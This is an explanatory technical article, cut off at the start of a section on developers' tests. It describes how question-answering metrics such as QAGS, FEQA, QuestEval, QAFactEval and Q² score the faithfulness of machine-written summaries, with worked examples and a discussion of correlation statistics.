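# Question-Answering Metrics for Summary Faithfulness and Whether They Explain Their Scores

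## Faithfulness, and the idea of testing a summary with questions

Automatic summarisers turn a document, the source, into a shorter text. Most modern ones write new sentences instead of copying them from the source, and some of those sentences make claims the source does not support. Question-answering metrics test for this fault automatically. A question generation (QG) model writes questions about the summary, a question answering (QA) model answers them from the source, and the summary scores well if the answers agree with its wording. The best-known metrics are QAGS, FEQA, QuestEval and QAFactEval, all from 2020 to 2022. Their developers report that the scores agree with human judgments, and that a person can read the questions and answers to see what is wrong with a summary.

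### What faithfulness means

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, when its source supports every statement in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) say that a summary contains a hallucination if any part of its text is unsupported by the source. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count as hallucinations. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material the source lacks.

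*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives a clear example of an intrinsic error. A news article reported that the world's oldest person had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. The machine summary used that date for her death, stating that she "has died on March 5, 1898". The paper's extrinsic example concerns the basketball player Odom, whose condition was unknown when the article was written. The summary stated that he had been "found dead in a helicopter crash".

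The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors is not always clear. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) use "intrinsic" only for statements that the source contradicts. They class an invented death toll for an Italian earthquake as extrinsic, even though the article mentions "no immediate reports of injuries or damage".

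Faithfulness is a relation between two texts, so a summary can be true without being faithful. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article on the selection of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not mention the year of the election, but the journalist's one-line summary and one of the machine summaries both give it as 2016. That year is correct, but including it is unfaithful by the definition above. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source.

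Researchers disagree on whether true additions should count against a summary. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, so for the systems of 2020, a lack of support was a decent sign that a claim was false. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that people more often add outside facts on purpose, as context, while language models more often fabricate them, so checking against the source alone penalises people more. In its checks against outside knowledge, human summaries scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

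Faithfulness is also different from relevance and fluency. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) tested their metric, *QuestEval*, on SummEval, a set of expert ratings that rate these qualities separately. In SummEval, consistency is the proportion of facts in the summary that match the source, relevance is the balance of important against excess information, fluency is how well the text reads, and coherence covers its organisation. The sentence about the death in 1898 is fluent and reports the article's main event, and it fails only on consistency.

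### Two news datasets

Most of the evidence on these metrics comes from summaries of articles in two collections. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, pairs about 312,000 news articles with bullet-point highlights written by editors. It began as a reading test in which a model read an article and then filled in a name missing from a bullet point. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) restored the bullets and used them as summaries.

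*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the second collection, XSum, built from 226,711 BBC articles. The opening sentence of each article serves as the summary and the rest as the source. About 36% of the words in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% in CNN/DailyMail. For pairs of neighbouring words, the figures are 83% and about 54%. One XSum summary reports that a light aircraft killed "a man and a child" in an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The article describes them as a middle-aged man and a young girl, and places the beach in Caparica, south-west of Lisbon. Hardly any of the summary appears word for word in the article, so a checker has to infer that it is right.

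Systems that learn from XSum also make more mistakes. Durmus and colleagues asked annotators about sentences from one summariser, BertSum, leaving out any that copied the source. On average, 95% of annotators called a CNN/DailyMail sentence faithful, compared with 61% for an XSum sentence. XSum's human summaries are the journalists' opening sentences, which often contain facts, such as first names, that the rest of the article does not repeat. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), who introduced QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, therefore put the opening sentence back into the article before judging any summary against it.

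### Why word overlap misses errors

ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the single words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) that a summary shares with a reference, which is a summary that a person wrote for the same document. A summary can score highly even if it contradicts the reference. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and a second version that has "not" after "am", which reverses the meaning. If the first is the reference and the second is the summary, all seven words of the reference appear among the summary's eight, and five of the reference's six word pairs appear among the summary's seven. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is then 0.93 for ROUGE-1 and 0.77 for ROUGE-2.

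ROUGE has the same problem with real summaries. For the article on Goldsmith, Narayan and colleagues print a machine summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" has become mayor of London. The first name, the party and the result are all wrong, yet the summary's ROUGE-1 score is 45.7 out of 100. A sentence copied from the article, about the other parties' candidates, scores only 34.1. ROUGE is working as designed here, since it measures resemblance to the reference, which was about Goldsmith, and doesn't use the source article.

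The main alternative to question answering is the entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The probability it assigns to the source supporting a summary sentence can serve as a faithfulness score. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores followed human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE did, but other early results were poor. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this weakness to using models trained on pairs of sentences to judge whole documents. They split each document into sentences, scored each one against every summary sentence, and combined the results. Across six datasets, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and beat earlier methods by 5 points. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation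 Tasks* (2024) reports that entailment models can still fail when a summary shares most of its words with the source but differs in a few that matter, as with negation. More recently, *SAUCE* (2026) combines entailment with fact extraction, arguing that language models used as judges often overlook detailed contradictions in fluent text.

### Questions with and without answers

A QG model takes a text and a phrase from it, called the answer span, and writes a question that the phrase answers. A QA model takes a question and a text and returns an answer, which in the early metrics is usually a phrase from the text. Any collection of passages, questions and answers can train both models, since the QG model can learn to predict the question instead of the answer.

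Questions that the source does not answer are the hard case for testing faithfulness. Suppose a QG model generates "Where did the helicopter crash?" from the false summary about Odom. A QA model that must always pick a phrase will return some place name from the article, and if that happens to be the place in the summary, the invented crash passes the test. Early QA models behaved this way because every question in their usual training set, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), had an answer in its passage, so a model only had to find the phrase that looked most related to the question.

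Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, released SQuAD 2.0 to fix this. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that could not be answered from the given paragraph, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. For the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", the name of the act is the plausible wrong answer. Models trained on such data also estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable, and abstain when it passes a threshold.

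QA models were at first bad at recognizing unanswerable questions. In the 2018 tests, the best model scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5 on F1, which measures word overlap between answers on a scale up to 100 and here also gave credit for correct abstentions. About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the planted phrase. By 2020, the QA models that Wang and colleagues tried scored between 76 and 84 on the development portion of the same dataset. The QA and entailment methods are more alike than they look, because a QA model also has to decide whether the paragraph really supports a given answer, a resemblance that Rajpurkar and colleagues point out.

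### From reading tests to tests of faithfulness

Researchers used questions to test human readers' understanding of shortened texts long before they used models to answer such questions. In 1992 Morris, Kasper and Adams gave people shortened passages with multiple-choice questions from a business-school admission test, to find out how much a text could be shortened before comprehension suffered. Clarke and Lapata (2010), in *Discourse Constraints for Document Compression*, used the same idea to compare systems that shorten a document by deleting words. Two annotators agreed on five to eight factual questions for each of six source documents, and 116 volunteers answered them using only a shortened version. Readers of the output from Clarke and Lapata's system got 71% right, compared with 51% and 52% for two rival systems and 85% for human compressions.

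Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, replaced the readers with a QA model and the question writers with a simple rule. Their metric, APES, blanks out each name in the reference summary in turn, and the QA model tries to fill the blank from the machine summary. "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0 in the EPL" yields three questions, one for each club and one for the league. The score is the percentage of correct answers. On a small set of news summaries, APES had a correlation of 0.608 with human scores for content, just above the 0.599 of the best ROUGE variant. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) repeated the comparison but found APES below ROUGE. It also noted that the QA model in APES could answer only with names.

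APES still needs a human reference. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement by drawing the questions from the source article, in a metric that later papers call SummaQA. The paper tested SummaQA against human ratings of readability and relevance but did not test it for faithfulness. In 2020, QAGS and FEQA, which two groups developed at the same time, reversed the procedure by taking the questions from the summary and the answers from the source.

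The score measures different things depending on which text the questions come from, because questions drawn from one text can only test whether a second text contains the first one's content. If they come from the source, or from a reference that stands in for it, they measure coverage. If a summary of the Arsenal match adds an invented injury, the score may not change, because no question is about injuries. If the questions come from the summary, one of them will be about the injury, and the article won't contain an answer. But the summariser can then leave out the final score of the match without being penalised. As Wang and colleagues observe, a "summary" that reproduces the whole source would do perfectly.

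The human ratings in SummEval fit this reasoning. In their tests of QuestEval, Scialom and colleagues found that SummaQA had a correlation of 26.2 with relevance and 8.3 with consistency, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. For QAGS, the figures were 9.1 and 20.4. All four correlations are low, but each metric does better on the quality that its questions can test. QuestEval uses questions generated from both the source and the summary, and combines the results.

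The metrics use different models and formulas, but they test faithfulness in much the same five steps. An example from Wang and colleagues illustrates these steps. The source is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scores his first try of the season, Ryan Hall goes to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, and Leeds extend an unbeaten run to six matches. In the machine-generated summary, Kevin Sinfield scores the try and Hall is "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time.

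1. Select answers. A program picks out names and noun phrases from the summary, here "Kevin Sinfield", "Ryan Hall" and "six matches".
2. Generate questions. The QG model writes a question for each phrase, such as "Who scored their first try of the season?" for Sinfield.
3. Filter the questions. The program throws out duplicates, fragments and questions that the QA model cannot answer even from the summary.
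4. Answer from the source. The QA model returns "Joel Moon" for the try and "six matches" for the unbeaten run. For the question of who joined Leeds for the first time, it reports that the source has no answer.
5. Compare. Sinfield and Moon share no words, and Hall has nothing to match, so both questions score 0. The unbeaten run scores 1, and the average for the summary is one third.

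## How QAGS, FEQA, QuestEval and QAFactEval compute their scores

The rugby summary was easy to score because each pair of answers either matched exactly or had no words in common. Most pairs match only partly. The metrics differ in how they grade partial matches, which questions they keep, and how they combine the grades into one number. The published versions of QAGS, FEQA and QuestEval all grade answers by counting shared words.

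### Token F1

Token F1 measures how many words two answers share, ignoring word order. Precision is the share of the first answer's words that also occur in the second, recall is the share of the second answer's words that also occur in the first, and F1 is their harmonic mean. This equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0. Before comparing the answers, the standard SQuAD scoring script converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, reimplements the same clean-up.

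Take an invented source of two sentences: "The council of Leeds approved a new bridge on Tuesday. It will cost 12 million pounds and open in 2027." A machine summary reads: "Leeds council approved a bridge costing 15 million pounds on Tuesday." It gets the cost wrong and everything else right. A metric of this kind might generate one question for each noun phrase in the summary:

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the source | Shared words | Token F1 |
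|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the bridge? | Leeds council | The council of Leeds | 2 | 0.80 |
| What did Leeds council approve? | a bridge | a new bridge | 1 | 0.67 |
| How much does the bridge cost? | 15 million pounds | 12 million pounds | 2 | 0.67 |
| When did the council approve it? | Tuesday | Tuesday | 1 | 1.00 |

For the question about the council, the two answers contain five words in total after "the" is removed, and they have two words in common, so the score is (2 × 2)/5 = 4/5. For the question about the cost, the answers contain six words in total and have two in common, so the score is 4/6. The average over the four questions is 0.78.

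The wrong answer about the cost scores the same as the correct answer about the bridge because token F1 gives every word equal weight. It does so even though "15" is the word that matters in "15 million pounds" and leaving out "new" does no harm. If the summary had given the right cost, its average would have been 0.87. The error therefore lowers the score by only 0.08, less than the 0.13 lost to harmless differences in wording.

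Token F1 can also give correct answers no credit. Scialom and colleagues give the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which name the same organisation but score 0. Durmus and colleagues give an example in which one text has "Donald Trump" and the other has "the President of the United States Donald Trump". That pair scores 0.50 under the rule above.

### Questions from the summary: QAGS and FEQA

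Wang and colleagues derive QAGS from a general formula. Call the source D, the summary S, a question q and an answer a. A QG model assigns a probability to every possible question about the summary, p(q | S). A QA model assigns a probability to every possible answer, given the question and one of the two texts: p(a | q, D) for the source and p(a | q, S) for the summary. If sim is any measure of how similar two sets of answer probabilities are, the faithfulness of the summary is

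Faithfulness = E [ sim( p(a | q, D), p(a | q, S) ) ], with q drawn from p(q | S)

The E stands for expected value. Faithfulness is the average similarity between the answers from the source and those from the summary, with each question weighted by its probability.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are too many possible questions. Drawing questions at random would approximate it, but the estimate would be noisy unless the sample were large. Wang and colleagues instead use beam search, which builds a question word by word and keeps only the most probable partial versions at each step. This requires fewer questions, but they accept that it may bias the estimate because it always favours the most probable ones. To simplify the comparison of answers, QAGS takes only the most probable answer from each text and computes the token F1 of the two.

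QAGS uses a standard language-processing program to extract 10 names and noun phrases from the summary as answer spans. If there are more than 10, it drops some, and if there are fewer, it repeats some at random. The QG model is BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. Wang and colleagues trained it further on NewsQA, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about CNN articles. Beam search returns 10 questions for each span, for 100 candidates in total. QAGS filters these as in the rugby example and keeps the 20 most probable of the rest. If fewer than 20 remain, it samples at random to make up the number. The QA model is a large version of BERT, another pretrained model, trained further on SQuAD 2.0.

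These settings make some facts count more than others. The Leeds summary has only four noun phrases, so QAGS would have to repeat some of them to reach 10, and the 20 questions it kept would not be spread evenly. If eight were about Tuesday and four were about each of the other phrases, the score would be 0.83 instead of 0.78, even though the summary and its error would be the same.

QAGS uses the answer span only to generate the question. The QA model then answers that question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the metric compares the two answers. FEQA runs the QA model only on the source and compares its answer with the original span, which Durmus and colleagues call the "gold" answer. FEQA therefore needs less computation, but it depends more on the quality of each question. For example, the QG model might be given "15 million pounds" and write a clumsy question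 that actually asks what the council approved. Under QAGS, the QA model would probably answer "a bridge" from the summary and "a new bridge" from the source, which match fairly well. FEQA would compare the source answer with "15 million pounds" and give a score of 0, for a reason unrelated to the error in the summary.

FEQA also trains its question generation (QG) model differently, on data that Durmus and colleagues adapted from QA2D, a dataset that pairs statements with the questions they answer. The QG model receives a sentence such as "Sally was born in 1958", with the year marked, and learns to produce "When was Sally born?" Because this changes little beyond the word order, Durmus and colleagues expected the model to work on other subjects too. A parser finds the noun phrases and a separate program finds the names. The paper describes no filter for bad questions. The QA model is a smaller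 BERT, with one version trained on the original SQuAD and another on SQuAD 2.0. If the SQuAD 2.0 version finds no answer, FEQA counts this as a wrong answer. FEQA scores each summary sentence separately, as the average F1 over its questions.

### Adding questions from the source: QuestEval

QuestEval generates questions from both the summary and the source, and computes a separate score for each set. The precision score measures how far the source confirms the summary's answers, much as the QAGS and FEQA scores do. The recall score measures how far the summary answers the questions generated from the source. Both scores describe whole texts and are different from the word precision and word recall used to calculate token F1.

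Both directions use the same two models, built on the pretrained text-to-text model T5, one to generate questions and one to answer them. QA(T, q) is the QA model's answer to question q from text T. The model can also return "unanswerable", written ε, and QA(ε | T, q) is the probability it assigns to ε. For any text T, QuestEval takes each name and noun as an answer span r, generates questions for it, and keeps a question only if the QA model returns exactly r from T. This filter is stricter than the one in QAGS, which requires only that the QA model find some answer in the summary.

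If N question-answer pairs (q, r) from the summary pass the filter, the precision score is

Precision = (1 / N) × Σ F1( QA(D, q), r )

The sum runs over all the pairs, so the score is the average token F1 between the answers from the source and the answer spans. For the Leeds summary, with one question per noun phrase, it is the 0.78 computed above. In practice each span has several questions, because Scialom and colleagues run beam search with a width of 20 and keep every distinct version of a question. A span with more versions therefore has more weight in the average, as in QAGS.

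The recall score uses the pairs that the source generates:

Recall = Σ W(q, D) × ( 1 − QA(ε | S, q) ) / Σ W(q, D)

Here 1 − QA(ε | S, q) is answerability, the probability that the summary contains an answer to the question. W(q, D) is a weight between 0 and 1 for the question's importance. SummaQA, the earlier metric that drew its questions from the source, gave every question a weight of 1. Scialom and colleagues varied the weight because a summary has to leave things out, and they wanted to penalise it less for omitting minor details.

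They trained another model to supply the weights, using existing summaries as training data. Given an article and its human-written summary, they generated questions from the article and ran the QA model on the summary. They labelled a question important if the model found an answer there and unimportant if it didn't. A question's weight is the probability that the trained model gives to "important", so it reflects what the editors of a particular dataset chose to include. Scialom and colleagues point out that a buyer and a seller might want different facts from the same contract, and suggest training other weights for other uses.

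Suppose that the Leeds article yields three questions, with these invented values:

| Question from the source | Weight | Answerability from the summary | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will the bridge cost? | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| When will the bridge open? | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| What did the council approve? | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The products add up to 1.47 and the weights to 2.0, so the recall score is 0.735. With equal weights it would be 0.67, since the missing opening year would count as much as the cost. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

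QuestEval = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

For the Leeds summary this gives 0.76.

The recall score credits the cost question almost in full, although the summary answers it wrongly. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that a summary "could answer the question incorrectly" and still receive credit, and they explain why they use a different measure in each direction. For recall, they wanted to know whether the summary covers a topic, however it words the answer, so they used answerability, which gives credit for "ACL" where token F1 would give none. For precision, they argue that the source's answer must mean the same thing as the summary's, so they chose F1 as more likely to catch a false statement.

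The division of labour works only if a false detail lowers precision by more than it raises recall, and in the Leeds example it does not. If the summariser had left out the cost and written "Leeds council approved a bridge on Tuesday," precision would rise to 0.82, because the cost question would disappear from the average. But the answerability of the cost question might drop from 0.9 to 0.1, lowering recall to 0.415 and the final score to 0.55. QuestEval would then give 0.76 to the summary with a false cost and 0.55 to the one that omits it. Precision alone ranks the two correctly, by a margin of 0.04. The weights make the problem worse, because the more important a question is, the more a wrong answer to it raises recall.

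An example in the QuestEval paper does not quite match the formula for the same reason. The source describes a Buckingham Palace guard, and the generated question is "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?" One summary answers St James's Palace, which the paper marks as wrong. But the question comes from the source, so it counts toward the recall score. If a QA model found "St James's Palace" in the summary, it would give the question high answerability, and the summary would get credit. The error can lower the score only through a question generated from the summary. Even then, the wrong answer would get partial credit, with a token F1 of 0.40, because "St James's Palace" and "Buckingham Palace" share a word.

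QuestEval generates questions from both the summary and the source, but it still gives a near-perfect score to a "summary" that copies the whole source, a flaw Wang and colleagues noticed in QAGS. Every question that passes the filter has the same answer in both texts, so precision is 1. Each question from the source can also be answered from the copy, so recall is close to 1. QuestEval penalises omissions but has no term for length.

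The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are deliberately written to trick a model, whereas those in QuestEval usually arise because a short summary doesn't mention the subject. Scialom and colleagues therefore added training data by pairing SQuAD questions with randomly chosen paragraphs and labelling these pairs unanswerable.

Much of QuestEval's running time goes to questions from the source, because the source is longer than the summary and yields more of them. On CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval took 2.53 seconds per document on a single graphics card. Storing and reusing the source questions, which are the same for every summary of an article, reduced the time to 1.82 seconds.

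### Differences between the QuestEval paper and its software

The formulas above come from the November 2021 conference version of the paper. The preprint from that spring has the same formulas, and both versions use token F1 alone for precision. The preprint's models were trained on SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, while the final paper's main models were trained only on SQuAD 2.0.

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) later described a different calculation in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. They state that QuestEval grades each answer by averaging three numbers: word overlap, answerability and BERTScore. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, so it can recognise synonyms. It matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

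The QuestEval project page supports their account. Its identifier for version 0.2.4 lists "answerability", "bertscore" and "f1" as the score types. According to the page, the code has changed since the paper, the input format for the question weights is no longer correct, and anyone who needs the weights should use an earlier version. The paper and the later description are therefore both right, but they describe different versions of the metric.

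*Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021), a follow-up by some of QuestEval's developers, gives a likely reason for the change. It adapts the metric to texts rewritten in easier words, where synonyms are common and token F1 wrongly penalises them. It confirms that the original QuestEval used F1 and considers BERTScore as a replacement.

Adding answerability to the average has a drawback for measuring faithfulness. The paper's argument for F1 was that an answer in the source is not enough if it differs from the summary's answer. In the Leeds example, the source says what the bridge costs, so answerability would be close to 1. Averaging that with the F1 of 0.67 and a BERTScore that is probably no lower, because the two phrases are so similar, gives the false cost a score of at least 0.78. The newer calculation gives higher scores to paraphrases, but also to this error.

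Readers comparing published results therefore need to know which version each study ran. Vallejo, Baldwin and Frermann (2022) report in *Evaluating the Examiner* that they used version 0.1.1, which the developers point to for reproducing the paper's scores. Repro's third-party wrapper, documented in *Scialom et al. (2021)*, uses version 0.0.1 for summarisation, also on the developers' recommendation. The models can also differ. The final paper reports using T5-base, while Kamoi and colleagues describe T5-large. The identifier on the project page is meant to settle such questions by recording the version, models and score types together.

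Vallejo and colleagues also describe how the software handles long documents. Pretrained models of this kind typically accept about 512 tokens at a time, fewer than many articles contain. QuestEval generates and answers its questions within a window of five sentences around each noun, so document length does not matter.

An example on the project page shows how hard the absolute scores are to interpret. In the source, winners of the Kate Greenaway medal also receive the Colin Mears award. The text being scored says the winner is "given to" that award, which makes no sense, and it scores 0.54. A second text, about membership of a boy band, is clumsy but much closer to its source, and it scores only 0.57.

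### Replacing word overlap: QAFactEval and Q²

The other way to improve on token F1 is to use a model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) divided the procedure into components, tried several options for each, and gave the name QAFactEval to the combination that worked best on the development portion of Laban and colleagues' SummaC datasets. It generates questions only from the summary. Fabbri and colleagues believe that questions from the source, as in QuestEval, may mix faithfulness with relevance.

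QAFactEval uses noun phrases as answer spans. A summary has more than 10 of these on average, compared with about three names. The QG model is BART-large trained on QA2D, the dataset that FEQA uses. Its questions are about 17 tokens long, compared with about 10 for the other QG models in the study, and only about a fifth of the words in its questions are absent from the summary. The QA model, Electra-large, also predicts whether a question is answerable. QAFactEval discards questions that the model classifies as unanswerable from the summary, and scores any remaining question 0 if the model classifies it as unanswerable from the source.

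For the other questions, a model called LERC compares the two answers by predicting how a person would rate their agreement from 1 to 5, given the question and the passage. It was trained on 40,000 crowdworker judgments of answers from QA models. Fabbri and colleagues retrained it from a stronger pretrained model whose training had included question answering. The QAFactEval score is the average over all questions that pass the filter.

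Two of the paper's examples show how LERC differs from token F1. In one, the summary span is "Andros Townsend's call-up" and the source answer is "Townsend's call-up". LERC gives this pair 1.00, where token F1 would give 0.80. In the other, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but the Bucks in the summary. LERC gives "the Rockets" and "the Bucks" 0.20, where token F1 would give 0. These values look like ratings from 1 to 5 divided by five. If so, a completely wrong answer still gets 0.20, and a question scores 0 only when the source has no answer.

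The zero for unanswerable questions is meant to catch intrinsic errors, such as the summary that gave the date of birth of the world's oldest person as the date of her death. If a QA model has to answer "When did the world's oldest person die?" from the source, it may well return the only full date there. That answer would match the summary's, and any method of comparing the two would give full marks. A model that can recognise that the source does not give the date of death avoids this.

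The rule depends on the QA model correctly identifying which questions are answerable. In another example from Fabbri and colleagues, an article reports that the rock group Twisted Sister will perform two shows, and the summary reads "The band will perform two shows." The QA model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so this correct statement scored 0. When forced to answer, the model returned "Twisted Sister", which received a LERC score of 0.80.

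Fabbri and colleagues also built QAFactEval-NLI, a version that includes an entailment model (NLI stands for natural language inference, another name for judging entailment). It sorts the scores for the individual answers into a histogram, and a small trained network turns the histogram into one number. A final layer combines this number with the score of SCConv, the trained version of SummaC. The extra parts have few parameters, so the researchers could train them either on 50,000 artificial examples or on the small sets of human labels in the SummaC development data.

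Entailment can also replace the comparison of answers itself. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, designed a metric for chatbots that are supposed to base their replies on a given text, such as a sentence from Wikipedia. The reply takes the place of the summary and the given text takes the place of the source. Q² grades each pair of answers by the following rules:

1. If the answers are identical, the score is 1.
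2. If the QA model finds no answer in the source, the score is 0.
3. Otherwise, an entailment model receives the question followed by the source's answer, and judges whether this supports the question followed by the reply's answer. The score is 1 if it does and 0 if it contradicts it.
4. If the entailment model finds neither support nor contradiction, the score is the token F1.

Honovich and colleagues illustrate the third rule with the question "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?" The source's answer is "Los Angeles" and the reply's is "LA". The two answers share no words, but an entailment model can detect that one supports the other. Including the question gives the model some context, since "LA" alone could mean other things.

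On the Leeds summary, this method would separate the false cost from the correct bridge if the entailment model judged each pair correctly. "The council of Leeds" supports "Leeds council", and "a new bridge" supports "a bridge", so both score 1. "12 million pounds" contradicts "15 million pounds" as an answer to the same question, so the cost scores 0. The average is 0.75, and a summary with the right cost would get 1.00. The error lowers the score three times as much as it does under token F1, and differences in wording don't lower it at all.

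Entailment also depends on direction, which suits a faithfulness metric because a faithful summary may be vaguer than its source but may not add detail. If the source mentioned only "a bridge" and the summary called it "a new bridge", the source would no longer support the summary, and the pair's score would drop from 1 to its token F1 of 0.67. Token F1 is 0.67 in both directions.

Q² generates up to five questions for each name or noun phrase and uses the highest-ranked one that the QA model, reading the reply, answers with exactly the original phrase. It discards questions about "I", "you", "my" and "your", because a chatbot's opinions and small talk have no source to agree with. If no question survives, the entailment model compares the whole reply with the source and gives 1 for support, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neither. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of faithfulness metrics, later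 applied Q² to summaries. It used a much larger model, T5 with 11 billion parameters, for all three tasks, and relaxed the filter so that the QA model's answer only had to have a high enough token F1 with the original phrase.

### The metrics compared

The table describes QuestEval as published. For the other metrics, the last two columns refer to questions about the summary or, for Q², about the reply.

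| Metric | Questions come from | Questions kept | Comparison of answers | If no answer is found | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Summary | The 20 most probable that the summary can answer | Token F1 between the answers from source and summary | 0 | Average over questions |
| FEQA | Summary sentence | All | Token F1 between the source's answer and the answer span | 0 | Average over questions, for each sentence |
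| QuestEval | Summary and source | Those whose own text gives back the exact answer span | Token F1 for precision, answerability for recall | 0 for precision, close to 0 for recall | Harmonic mean of precision and weighted recall |
| QAFactEval | Summary | Those that the summary can answer | LERC | 0 | Average over questions |
| Q² | Chatbot reply, later also summaries | The best one for each span that gives back the exact span | Exact match, then entailment, then token F1 | 0 | Average over questions, or entailment alone if there are none |

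Filtering affects the score in a way the formulas don't show. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a metric can't evaluate a span if it discards the question for that span. If the question about the cost failed the filter in the Leeds example, the error would drop out of the average and the precision score would rise from 0.78 to 0.82. A stricter filter removes more bad questions, but it may also leave more of the summary unchecked.

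The choice of answer spans limits the metrics in a similar way. The spans are names and noun phrases, so no question has a verb as its answer. If the Leeds summary stated that the council had "rejected" the bridge, the spans would stay the same. The false verb could affect the score only by appearing in a question, such as "Who rejected the bridge?", which the QA model would then have to classify as unanswerable from the source. If the model failed to account for the verb and returned "the council of Leeds", the metric would not detect the error.

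Averaging can also hide a single serious error among many correct details. *TRUE* cites a summary in which police questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she had "worked illegally", whereas the article mentions claims that she was paid for fake work. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions had the same answer in both texts. *TRUE* suggests taking the lowest score instead of the average, though this causes more false alarms. It would help only if the metric compared answers reliably. With token F1, the lowest score for the Leeds summary is 0.67 whether the cost is right or wrong, because the harmless difference between "a bridge" and "a new bridge" already scores that low. With the entailment rules of Q², the lowest score is 0 for the wrong cost and 1 for the right one.

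## Correlation with human ratings of whole summaries

The main evidence for all four metrics is that their scores agree with human ratings. People rate a set of summaries for faithfulness, the metric scores the same summaries, and a statistic measures how well the two match. The results vary widely. For instance, QuestEval separates faithful from unfaithful summaries well on one dataset but hardly better than chance on another. Some of that variation comes from the choice of statistic.

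### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If xᵢ is the metric's score for summary i, yᵢ is the human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Pearson's correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. Some papers multiply it by 100. Rank correlations use only the order of the summaries. Spearman's applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's is the share of summary pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human ratings, minus the share that it puts in the opposite order.

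Suppose people rate four summaries 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and a metric scores them 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.95. The metric puts the summaries in the same order as people do, so both rank correlations are 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.83, because the first three scores are close together while the ratings are evenly spaced. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would leave all three correlations unchanged, so a user can't judge from a high correlation whether 0.64 is a good score.

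Accepting or rejecting summaries by their scores requires a threshold. *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines balanced accuracy as the average of the share of supported texts that the evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. If only the fourth summary above is fully faithful, a threshold of 0.9 gives a balanced accuracy of 100%. A threshold of 0.63 also accepts the third summary and gives 83%, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts all four and gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading on a lopsided dataset. In SummEval, about 82% of the summaries count as faithful under a strict rule, so a program that accepted every summary would be right about 82% of the time.

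The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

All of these can describe individual summaries or whole summarisation systems. A system-level correlation first averages the scores of each system, which lets errors on individual summaries cancel out, and it usually uses few data points. *LongSumEval* (2026) gives QuestEval a Kendall correlation of 0.567 for consistency on SummEval. This is probably a system-level figure, because 16 systems with 94 of their 120 pairs in the right order would give the same value. *TRUE* objects to system-level correlation because it does not show how often a metric catches an unfaithful text. The figures below are for individual summaries or sentences unless stated otherwise.

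### The developers' own tests

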